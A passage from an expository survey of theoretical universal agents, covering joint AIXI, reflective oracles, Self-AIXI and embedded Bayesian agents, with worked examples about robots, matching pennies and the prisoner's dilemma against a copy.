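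Joint AIXI is an agent that applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, whereas AIXI applies a similar prior only to environments that take actions as input. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI conditions its prior on the history and that action and predicts the next percept. It otherwise plans like AIXI.

The action now affects the weights. Suppose the delivery robot has two equally weighted hypotheses. In one, the short corridor is clear and the robot takes it with probability 0.9. In the other, it is blocked and the robot takes it with probability 0.1. When the robot considers the short corridor, conditioning on that action raises the probability that it is clear from 0.5 to 0.9. With the earlier rewards of 10 points for a clear corridor and 4 for turning back, its estimated value rises from 7 to 9.4. The robot therefore prefers it to the long corridor, which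 is worth 8. (Planning in this way is a form of evidential decision theory.)

The distortion comes from hypotheses that link the robot's behaviour to the state of the corridor. Wyeth and Hutter consider a mixture without these links, where each hypothesis pairs a policy with an independent environment and its prior weight is the product of their separate weights. They show that the actions then cancel out and the mixture over environments is essentially AIXI's. The full Solomonoff prior also includes the linked hypotheses.

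### Why the agent is outside its own hypothesis class

Experience would correct such a false link if the agent's hypothesis class had a grain of truth about the whole history, including the agent's own choices.

The class contains every process whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. Joint AIXI's predictions are already harder to compute than these probabilities. Each prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and because the estimates of both keep rising, the estimate of the ratio can move either way. A program can produce estimates that converge to the true ratio, but it cannot determine how close they are.

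To choose an action, the agent then has to compare the consequences of these predictions. If two actions are exactly equally good, its estimate of which is better may keep changing forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Without that margin, even a program that can revise its answer any finite number of times may be unable to compute AIXI's choices.

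The agent's choices generally come from a process that is harder to compute than anything in its model class, although its behaviour may be simple in a particular case. Without a grain of truth, the agent loses the usual guarantee for both its percepts and its actions, even if the environment is a very short program that would have had plenty of prior weight if modelled alone.

### An environment that copies each action

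Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the agent's actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an opponent picks them. They then consider one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its only percept is a reward equal to that number.

They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the joint predictor never fully learns this rule. Its probability for the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of percepts shrinks towards zero. AIXI's mixture cannot fail like this, because its total error here is at most ln(1/w) for every sequence of actions.

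The result follows from a theorem about passive prediction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They studied whether Solomonoff's method can learn a simple pattern in one part of a sequence when the rest has no pattern, such as learning to label images when the labels follow a rule but the choice of images doesn't. Experts had been unable to answer this question for six years. In the copying environment, the actions correspond to the images and the percepts to the labels.

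The proof uses the programs in the mixture that stop producing output. For a chosen number n, it builds a string one bit at a time. Whenever the programs that continue the string with a particular bit turn out to have a total weight above 2^-n, it adds the opposite bit. Each such step discards at least 2^-n of the weight, so the process must end. At that point, hardly any weight is left on programs that continue the string with either bit.

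But the string itself keeps substantial weight, because a short program can build it from n alone. That weight shrinks only about as fast as 1/n², while the weight on continuations shrinks like 2^-n, so for large n almost all of the programs that fit the string stop at its end. Lattimore and colleagues join many of these strings together and then write every bit twice, so that every second bit copies the one before.

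The predictor's mistake is thus to keep assigning considerable probability to the sequence ending. Some researchers interpret this missing probability as AIXI's chance of death. Of the two possible bits, the predictor eventually gives overwhelmingly more probability to the correct one.

### What normalisation repairs

This suggests rescaling the probabilities of the possible percepts at each step so that they add up to 1. If the correct bit has a probability of 0.5, the wrong bit 0.01 and the end of the sequence 0.49, rescaling the two bits raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.98.

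With this normalised prior, Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts. The probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 for every sequence of actions, even one that an opponent picks. The proof again comes from Lattimore and colleagues. In a deterministic environment, a program can find the step where a hypothesis first predicts a wrong percept and cut the hypothesis off there. The hypotheses that fail at a given step then behave like programs that print one finite string and stop, and their share of the weight approaches zero as the history grows.

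The theorem gives no rate of learning, whereas the usual guarantee bounds the total error. It also doesn't cover environments that involve chance, such as a corridor that is clear on 70% of days. Lattimore and colleagues left that case open, and Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to it.

The negative theorem relies on a damaging sequence of actions that an opponent constructs and no program can compute. Joint AIXI picks its own actions, and Wyeth and Hutter stress that it may never produce such a sequence, so the theorem does not show that joint AIXI itself fails. In the copying environment, for example, the best policy is to output 1 for ever. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, its whole history would be easy to compute, and the ordinary guarantee would apply. Nobody has shown that it would settle on that policy, or that it behaves well in reasonable environments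 generally.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a variant that converts each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing. Its weights change only according to how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts, as in the formula for intervening. The variant's mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so the variant keeps AIXI's guarantee up to a constant.

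The drawback is that the agent stops learning about itself from its actions. A hypothesis that predicts the percepts well loses no weight for constantly mispredicting the agent's actions. To learn safely from its own actions, an agent needs a hypothesis class that contains the agent itself. Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI with access to a special kind of oracle, was designed to provide such a class.

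## Reflective oracles and agents that predict each other

An agent may have to predict itself to predict other agents, because they act on what they expect it to do. In the game matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails at the same time. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If each program starts by running the other, the simulations regress forever and neither program finishes. A better method of prediction would not help, because no pair of correct predictions exists. If Ann is going to play heads, Bob foresees this and plays tails, but Ann foresees that too and plays tails to match him. The same argument rules out tails. A halting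 oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, would not solve the problem either. It would let Ann predict an ordinary program but not, in general, one that uses the same oracle.

Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting the players randomise. If Ann and Bob each play heads with probability 1/2, each can correctly forecast the other's probabilities. Neither can gain by switching to another strategy, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But the definition of equilibrium doesn't explain how the players would arrive at the right forecasts, and game theory has to list the players separately from the rest of the world.

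### Learning to predict an opponent

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that players can learn such forecasts under certain conditions. The game repeats forever, and everyone sees all past actions. Each player knows their own payoffs and has a prior over the strategies that each opponent might follow for the whole game. They choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff, counting later payoffs for less. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that their opponents are rational.

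The crucial condition is that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the strategies the others actually use. Bayesian updating then makes everyone's forecasts accurate in the long run. Since each player also best-responds to those forecasts, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. More exactly, for any small ε, play from some point on is close to that of an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

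This condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on that player's beliefs, so a suitable class of strategies has to include the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides a small example. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains in any single round by defecting. One class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round (possibly "never"), or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects an opponent of this kind does best to cooperate until the opponent is likely to defect soon, then defect first. This strategy is also in the class, so the class contains its own best responses.

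Adding one more strategy can destroy this property. Leike and colleagues point out that once the class includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response may lie outside the class. After both players have defected, it may be worth cooperating once in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and will follow, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

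### Why rational players may fail to learn

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that the problem is general. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) illustrates his point with two players who each believe the other is flipping a biased coin. Suppose Ann starts with a uniform prior over the bias and sees Bob play heads in six of the first ten rounds. Her probability for heads is now 7/12, so she plays heads for certain. Bob reasons in the same way about her. Each therefore treats the other's next action as random when it is certain. As their estimates change, they also switch between heads and tails, so neither behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, the only behavior the other's prior allows.

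Nachbar's theorem covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others and in which a player does better by responding to the opponent's action than by committing first. It identifies four conditions that no class of strategies can meet together:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of actions.
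- For every randomised strategy, the class has a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the class.

Matching pennies shows why they conflict. Suppose Ann's best response is a deterministic strategy in the class. Swapping heads and tails turns it into a strategy for Bob that always plays the opposite of her choice, and this strategy must also be in the class. If Ann learned to predict it, she would match it and win. But it differs from her choice every round, so she cannot have learned to predict it.

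Foster and Young's theorem applies to two-player games like matching pennies, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Before play starts, each payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution, and each player learns only their own payoffs. The players maximise expected discounted reward and may use any forecasting rule based on past actions, Bayesian or not. If the changes are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of their forecasts does not go to zero. Play also fails to approach a Nash equilibrium.

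The argument is easiest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose Ann draws payoffs of $1 for matching on heads and $1.02 for matching on tails. She is willing to randomise only if the probability q she gives to Bob playing heads satisfies q = 1.02 × (1 − q), which makes q about 0.50495. After ten rounds, there are about a million possible histories. Her forecasting rule gives one forecast for each, and these forecasts don't depend on her payoffs. The chance that any of them exactly equals the required number is therefore zero, so Ann plays one action for certain. Bob does too. One of them loses each round and would have chosen the other action after a good forecast, so at least one of them makes a bad forecast in every round.

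The economist James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for short-sighted players. Patient players can also reward and punish each other over time, so Foster and Young need a longer proof. They show that good predictions would require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again depends on an exact tie that has probability zero.

An outside observer may still be able to predict the players' average behaviour. In matching pennies, if each player assumes that the other will keep choosing heads and tails at their past frequencies, those frequencies approach one half, even though the players keep mispredicting the next round.

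### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues proposed letting the source of the predictions randomise too. Let M be a program that may flip coins and consult an oracle O, and let p be a fraction between 0 and 1. The question to the oracle is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if, for every such question,

P(M outputs 1) > p means that O must answer yes;

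P(M outputs 0) > 1 − p means that O must answer no;

and in all other cases O may give either answer or choose at random.

These probabilities are for M running with this same oracle. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle may give either answer only when p equals the probability that M outputs 1. If M can run forever, the oracle may have this freedom over a range of p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.5 and no for every p above 0.7, but it may give either answer for p from 0.5 to 0.7.

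Now suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

If r is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, so r would be 1. If r is above 1/2, the program outputs 0 more than half the time, and the oracle must always answer no, so r would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the rules permit a random answer.

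Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this program's query with a fair coin flip. Other thresholds work similarly. If the program queries the oracle on whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, the oracle must answer yes 20% of the time, so that the probability is exactly 0.8.

A program can still learn its own probability to any desired precision. For the program with the threshold of 1/2, a search might start at 1/2 and get a random answer. If the answer is yes, it asks about 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, and gets a no each time, approaching 1/2 from above. If the first answer is no, it approaches from below. The program can't confirm that its probability is exactly 1/2, and this is how the oracle avoids a contradiction.

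The same device works for the corridor whose congestion had no correct forecast. Suppose one robot asks the oracle whether the probability of congestion is above 50% and passes the answer on to the others. They avoid the corridor after a yes, which makes the probability 10%, and use it after a no, which makes the probability 90%. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the overall probability is 50%, which is consistent with its answers.

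### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof is a more general version of the fixed-point argument for public forecasts. It uses a table that lists every program's probability of outputting 1 and, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Fallenstein and colleagues define which new tables may follow from a given one. The new entry for a program must equal the average of the old entries for the states it could be in after one more step of computation. The new entry for the question of whether a program's probability of outputting 1 exceeds p must be 1 if the program's old entry is above p and 0 if it is below, but can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A table that may follow from itself describes a reflective oracle.

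Brouwer's theorem requires a single, continuous response, but the oracle's answer jumps from 0 to 1 at p. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem allows a set of responses to each table. Each set must be nonempty, closed and convex, where convex means that averages of permitted responses are also permitted. If a sequence of tables and permitted responses to them converges, the limiting response must also be permitted for the limiting table. Allowing any answer from 0 to 1 at the threshold meets these requirements because it fills the gap left by the jump. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem because there are infinitely many programs.

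### Agents as ordinary parts of the world

An agent can use the oracle to choose an action without simulating anyone. Suppose the delivery robot's short corridor has an expected value of 0.82 and the long one 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot writes a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.82 − 0.80 + 1) / 2 = 0.51.

The robot then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes the short corridor if the answer is yes. The comparison program may describe a world full of other agents, but the robot never runs it. It only calls the oracle once and acts on the answer. If the two corridors have exactly the same value, the oracle may answer at random, and the robot does equally well either way.

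In matching pennies, let a be the probability that Ann plays heads and b the probability that Bob does. Ann wins with probability b if she plays heads and 1 − b if she plays tails, so her comparison program outputs 1 with probability b. Bob's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above 1/2, the oracle's answers would make Ann play heads for certain and Bob therefore play tails for certain, so b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, Ann would play tails and Bob heads, so b would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so b must be 1/2, and a must be 1/2 for the same reason.

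Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with a finite number of players and actions, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and the oracle provides the random choices that game theory has to assume. But this result is about agents that already know what world they are in, which a learning agent also has to find out.

### A hypothesis class that contains the learner

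Leike and colleagues start with every environment that a program with access to a fixed reflective oracle can generate. If a program might run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to possible percepts, so the probabilities always add up to 1. They give each environment a prior weight, for example from a Solomonoff prior, and define a Bayesian agent that plans with the resulting mixture. This agent is a form of reflective AIXI, which Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor described in 2015.

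Ordinary AIXI's choices are harder to compute than the environments in its class because, like joint AIXI, it has to calculate ratios of probabilities and recognise ties. The reflective oracle removes both obstacles. A program can use it to approximate the mixture's probabilities from above and below, to any precision, and to break ties by comparing two actions.

The agent's policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle, just like the environments it considers. Environments that contain an equally capable agent, or a modified copy of the agent, have positive prior weight. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe a building that contains a second reflective AIXI, that building has a weight of 2^-1000, and the first agent's total expected error there is at most about 693 nats, even though the second agent reasons about the first in the same way. However, the agents must randomise between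 tied actions, because deterministic versions of their policies are typically not in the class.

Leike and colleagues also show that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's answers. The program numbers all possible questions. At stage k, it has provisional answers to the first k questions, which are probabilities in multiples of 2^-k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether any answer breaks the rules. If the answers pass, it moves on to more questions and finer probabilities, but if it can't extend them, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. It changes each answer significantly only a finite number of times, but there is no general way to know when it has made the last such change.

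### Where a grain of truth is not enough

Having a grain of truth doesn't ensure good actions when the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues construct two reflective Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the rules or that they have an opponent. Ann always plays the sequence heads, heads, tails, while Bob always plays heads, so Ann wins two rounds out of three. Bob could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads, but his prior gives a high probability to worlds in which any departure from constant heads brings zero reward forever. He therefore keeps playing heads and wins a third of the time. Ann sticks to her sequence because of a similar prior. Each predicts the results of their own actions well, but they never approach a Nash equilibrium.

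Thompson sampling avoids this trap because its random choice of hypothesis makes the agent explore. The agent picks an environment, follows the best policy for it until only a small share of the remaining discounted reward is left, then picks again. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before and the share is 10%, the agent keeps each pick for 22 steps. Leike and colleagues report that if all agents use this method with the reflective class, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of the best response approaches 1, for any computable game. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents. Agents using this method may still respond badly in situations that never arise, because they can't learn about them.

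### The 2025 solution

The original grain of truth problem concerned Bayesian players in a known game, without Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues wrote that convergence in this case followed immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) say the earlier paper did not fully state or prove this result, and they prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

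Wyeth and colleagues construct a single strategy, ζ, that can represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy in the reflective class, ζ assigns each sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that strategy assigns it. A weighted average of all the strategies would do the same, but Solomonoff-type weights add up to less than 1, and the average might fall outside the class. They therefore write a program that has its own source code and queries the oracle for the probability that its own completed version assigns to the actions so far. The program divides by this number to obtain the probability of the next action. There is no regress, because the program gets this prediction of itself from the oracle and never runs itself.

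If every player uses ζ to predict each opponent and plays the best response, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold, so play in any computable, infinitely repeated game approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising almost evenly. The players have to know the game but, contrary to the 2016 paper, don't have to know that the others are Bayesian.

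Wyeth and colleagues also extend the theory to any finite number of actions and prove the Thompson sampling result for unknown games under clearer conditions. The prior weights must add up to 1, and a program must be able to calculate them to any chosen precision. A standard Solomonoff prior doesn't meet these requirements.

The new class satisfies three of Nachbar's conditions but not the one about deterministic strategies. In round t, a contrary strategy can query the oracle about which action program t on a list of all programs is more likely to take, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action to which the contrary strategy gives zero probability. No deterministic strategy can therefore stand in for it. The earlier agent that contradicted each of its hypotheses in turn was outside its own hypothesis class,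 but with the oracle, the contrary strategy is itself on the list. When it reaches its own number, it queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite, so it plays each action with probability 1/2.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it draws payoffs from a continuous range, almost all of which no program can compute. The reflective class is countable, like the list of programs, and covers only computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can also create the exact ties to which Foster and Young gave probability zero. The players' mixture includes programs that sometimes run forever, and the oracle assigns their missing probability, which can shift the forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the impossibility result consistently, but it relies on an exactness that no ordinary learning process provides.

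### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, because another program could run it and do the opposite of what it answers. An approximation can therefore be wrong about some programs at every stage, and the convergence theorem gives no bound on how long correcting it takes. The search for an oracle is also very large, with about 10^30 possible sets of answers for the first ten questions alone if answers are in steps of 2^-10, although the search may not have to check them all.

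The theory also leaves out the time and computing power that thinking takes. Its agents can make predictions of unlimited difficulty before each action, while a real agent has to decide when to stop thinking. Fallenstein and colleagues accept that real agents have limited computing power, but suggest that studying ideal agents inside their environment could help separate the problems caused by this limit from those caused by being part of the world. On that view, reflective oracles show that the contradiction in matching pennies is avoidable in principle, but they don't give Ann and Bob a method they could use.

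Another limitation is that the agents must share an oracle. Suppose two robots must meet at either the east door or the west door, and they score 1 point if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. Each robot queries the oracle with a comparison program that, in effect, tests whether the other robot is more likely to go east. One reflective oracle can answer yes to both robots, another can answer no to both, and a third can answer both at random with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that produces it. If the robots use different oracles, one may go east and the other west, each confident that they will meet, even though each oracle is consistent.

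Experience could correct this mistake. Always going west is a computable policy, and the class contains every computable policy whichever oracle the designer chooses. In a repeated game, the robot at the east door would therefore have a grain of truth about the other robot. This isn't guaranteed for behaviour that depends on another oracle's answers to harder questions. The choice of oracle matters a great deal because, as Wyeth and colleagues note, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share the same oracle, though they speculate that this might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

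The assumption of a shared oracle is easier to defend when an agent predicts itself than when it predicts another agent of equal power, because it can use one oracle for both its self-model and its world model without having to agree on one with another agent. Wyeth and colleagues expect the convergence results to hold even if the real environment uses no oracle, as long as it belongs to the reflective class. They also apply the method to an agent that learns to predict its own policy instead of planning.

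## Self-AIXI and embedded universal agents

AIXI assumes that it will choose its later actions optimally, and no observation can correct this assumption. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns to predict its later actions from its past ones.

### An agent that learns its own policy

Self-AIXI keeps two Bayesian mixtures. AIXI's usual mixture over environments, ξ, predicts percepts, and a mixture over policies, ζ, predicts the agent's own actions. After each action, the agent raises the weights of the policies that gave that action a high probability, just as it reweights environments after each percept.

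Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming that it will then behave as ζ predicts. AIXI's formula contains a maximum at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI's has one only at the current step and averages over its predicted actions after that.

The delivery robot's two corridors show the difference. The long one is worth 8 points. The short one is clear with probability 0.7 and then earns 10. At an obstacle, the robot can turn back for 4 points or wait for 1. AIXI values the short corridor at 8.2 because it assumes that it would turn back. If Self-AIXI gives turning back a probability of q, it values the short corridor at

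0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (4q + (1 − q)) = 7.3 + 0.9q.

With q = 1/2 this is 7.75, so the robot takes the long corridor. It takes the short one only if q is above 7/9.

Suppose builders close the long corridor for a few weeks. The robot has to use the short one, and whenever it meets an obstacle it turns back, because 4 is more than 1. If it began by treating all values of q as equally likely, its estimate of q rises to 2/3 after the first obstacle, 3/4 after the second and 4/5 after the third. The short corridor is then worth 8.02, and the robot keeps using it when the long one reopens.

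Catt and colleagues describe this as an agent predicting its own small improvements. Each action it chooses is, by its own estimates, at least as good as following ζ. The policy mixture then learns to predict these better actions, so the next choice builds on them. Self-AIXI can also learn about a fault in its own choices. If something makes the robot wait at every obstacle, q falls towards 0, the value of the short corridor falls towards 7.3, and the robot correctly avoids that corridor.

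### When Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove that, in every environment in the agent's class, the expected gap between the value of Self-AIXI's policy and the best value any policy could achieve shrinks to zero, with both values measured under ξ. To extend this result to the agent's actual rewards, they also assume that ξ would correctly predict the results of following AIXI's policy.

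The main proof needs two assumptions. One is a grain of truth about the agent itself, meaning that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The predictions of ζ then converge to the agent's actual behaviour. An agent that already behaves as ζ predicts can gain little by improving on ζ for a single step, so this gain eventually falls below any small number β. A lemma then limits the total loss to

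β / (1 − γ(1 + α)),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward and α comes from the other assumption. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 18β.

Catt and colleagues gave no example of a large policy class that meets the first assumption. Adding the agent's policy to the class by hand may not work, because this changes ζ, which changes the estimated values and possibly the policy. The class has to be a fixed point of this process. In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor showed that reflective oracles provide such a class, as did Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter.

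The second assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", concerns actions the agent doesn't take. After any action, the agent may expect less than the best possible reward because it expects to choose badly later. On average, this shortfall after the worst available action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the agent's own action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. The robot that keeps to the long corridor violates this condition. It has no later decision to get wrong there, so its shortfall is zero. With q = 1/2, its shortfall after entering the short corridor would be 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45 points, which is more than any multiple of zero. The robot also never meets the obstacles that would correct q.

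Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a starker example. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it isn't sure it would choose to swim once in the water. Drowning would be much worse than staying put, so it never jumps in and never finds out whether it would swim. Wyeth objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it amounts to knowing in advance that the agent would swim.

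Catt and colleagues expected the condition to hold except in exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with an agent that plans further and further ahead as time passes. This restores convergence but brings back much of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to replace. In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in the other two. These results are encouraging for self-prediction, but they don't show that the condition holds.

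### Two models that learn separately

Self-AIXI updates the weights in its environment mixture only on percepts and those in its policy mixture only on its own actions. Suppose two delivery robots each run either version A of their software, which always takes the short corridor, or version B, which always takes the long one. If the first robot takes the short corridor, its policy mixture shifts towards A. Its action is also evidence about the second robot, which probably runs the same version, but the action doesn't change the weights in the first robot's environment mixture.

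Catt and colleagues count this separation as a safety advantage because engineers can examine the self-model on its own. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the separation means Self-AIXI models itself, but not as part of its environment.

Their alternative is the embedded Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. It has one mixture over universes, ρ, and updates the weights twice per step, once on the action it took and once on the percept that followed.

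Suppose the first robot thinks that A and B are equally likely and that the second robot has the same version with probability 0.9. The four possible universes then have these weights:

| | Second robot has A | Second robot has B |
|---|---|---|
| First robot has A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| First robot has B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before acting, the first robot estimates a 0.5 probability that the second will take the short corridor. After taking the short corridor itself, it raises this estimate to 0.9.

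Meulemans and colleagues measure such a link by dividing a universe's weight by the product of the separate weights of its policy and its environment, then taking the logarithm. When both robots have A, this is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. The usual limit on total prediction error falls by the same amount, from the 2 bits that separate mixtures would give to 1.15 bits. If the robots have different versions, the limit rises to 4.3 bits. But averaged over the prior, the joint mixture never predicts worse than separate ones. If no universe contains a link, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

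Such links should be common among AI systems. Meulemans and colleagues mention that several systems may come from the same base model or independently arrive at similar solutions to the same task.

### Planning inside a universe

A universe generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent must extract the part it can use for planning. Meulemans and colleagues use the probability of the next percept given the history and a candidate action, ρ(e | h, a). The "embedded best response" is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward when percepts follow these probabilities. This planning does not use ρ's predictions of the agent's later actions. In another version, the agent plans only k steps ahead and relies on its self-model after that, so with k = 1 it resembles Self-AIXI.

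If ρ gave some action zero probability, the calculation would involve dividing zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every finite history and every next action nonzero probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

If ρ also has a grain of truth, its predictions converge to the truth for both percepts and the agent's own actions. But the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior and its method of planning. If a designer changes the prior, the agent may behave differently, and the new prior then has to include a different true universe. An ordinary world model doesn't have this problem, because the building stays the same whatever prior the robot starts with.

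### The reflective universal inductor

Joint AIXI, which also applies one mixture to actions and percepts, lies outside its own hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues offer two ways to build a class that contains the agent, one using reflective oracles and the other using a new construction they call the reflective universal inductor.

In this second construction, programs write actions and percepts as a string of bits, and the predictor is a weighted mixture of all these programs. Each program may query an oracle about whether the predictor's probability for a bit b after a history h is greater than a fraction p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals p, in which case its answer may be random, as with a reflective oracle.

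This is circular, since the oracle's answers depend on the predictor, the predictor depends on the programs, and the programs depend on the oracle's answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every prior of the type they consider, at least one consistent set of answers exists. A universe containing an agent that uses the predictor is then another program in the mixture. Such an agent can predict itself, or another agent like it, without simulating either.

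The proof restricts how programs use the oracle. Before writing each bit, a program must decide, without consulting the oracle, the maximum number of questions it will ask. Planning over an unlimited future would break this rule, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and must rely on their self-models beyond that. Reflective oracles, by contrast, allow unlimited planning.

The two constructions also differ on programs that never finish. If a program has a 30% chance of running forever without writing its next bit, a reflective oracle may assign that 30% to either bit. The new predictor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's original method does. But all agents using the new predictor must share a prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether each prior has only one such predictor. Both constructions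 are idealisations that no real agent could run.

### Playing against a similar agent

An agent may choose differently when its action is evidence about another agent. The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against a copy of itself. Suppose two robots simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

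Let r be the probability that the other robot acts alike, whichever action the first one takes. The expected points are

cooperate: 3r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r

defect: 1 × r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better when 3r > 5 − 4r, which means r must be above 5/7, or about 0.71. With r = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 points on average and defecting earns 1.4. With r = 0.5, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 3.

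Evidential decision theory recommends choosing this way because it evaluates an action by the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and the robots choose separately, so neither can influence the other. If the other robot cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, even against an exact copy.

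Causal decision theory replaces P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) denotes an intervention. An embedded agent could plan this way by updating its weights on percepts but not on its own actions. It would have the same beliefs about universes but would defect.

### The dispute over which theory is right

The causal argument is that the other robot's choice doesn't depend on this robot's. If the other robot cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, and if it defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. On this view, cooperating is evidence that the other robot will cooperate too, but it earns fewer points than defecting in either case.

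Evidential decision theorists reply that two copies of a deterministic program with the same input always choose the same action. One copy therefore cannot get 5 points while the other gets 0, so both get 3 or both get 1. Meulemans and colleagues consider this reasoning rational for embedded agents. They also cite thought experiments by the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which causal decision theory leads to choices that are inconsistent over time.

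They also have a practical reason, which is that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. This makes the evidential theory a better description of how agents built from such models might act, but it isn't evidence that the agents would be right to act that way.

The same kind of conditioning caused the self-delusion in the prize-and-frog game, where the chosen box was linked to the prize for the experts but not for the model. An r of 0.9 can be just as misleading if it was estimated from other pairs of robots. Evidential reasoning is safest when the estimate of r applies to the agent's own choices, and a grain of truth about the agent helps ensure that it does.

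Experience can correct some mistakes about r. A robot that cooperates with an unrelated defector gets 0 and can see that the two acted differently. But if two copies always cooperate, neither observes what the other would have done if it had defected itself. Two copies that follow causal decision theory always defect, so neither learns what would have happened if it had cooperated. Each pair's experience is consistent with its own reasoning, although the first pair gets three times as much. The case for cooperating is therefore strongest when the agents have proof that they run the same program, and weaker when they must infer their similarity from behaviour.

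### Equilibria between embedded agents

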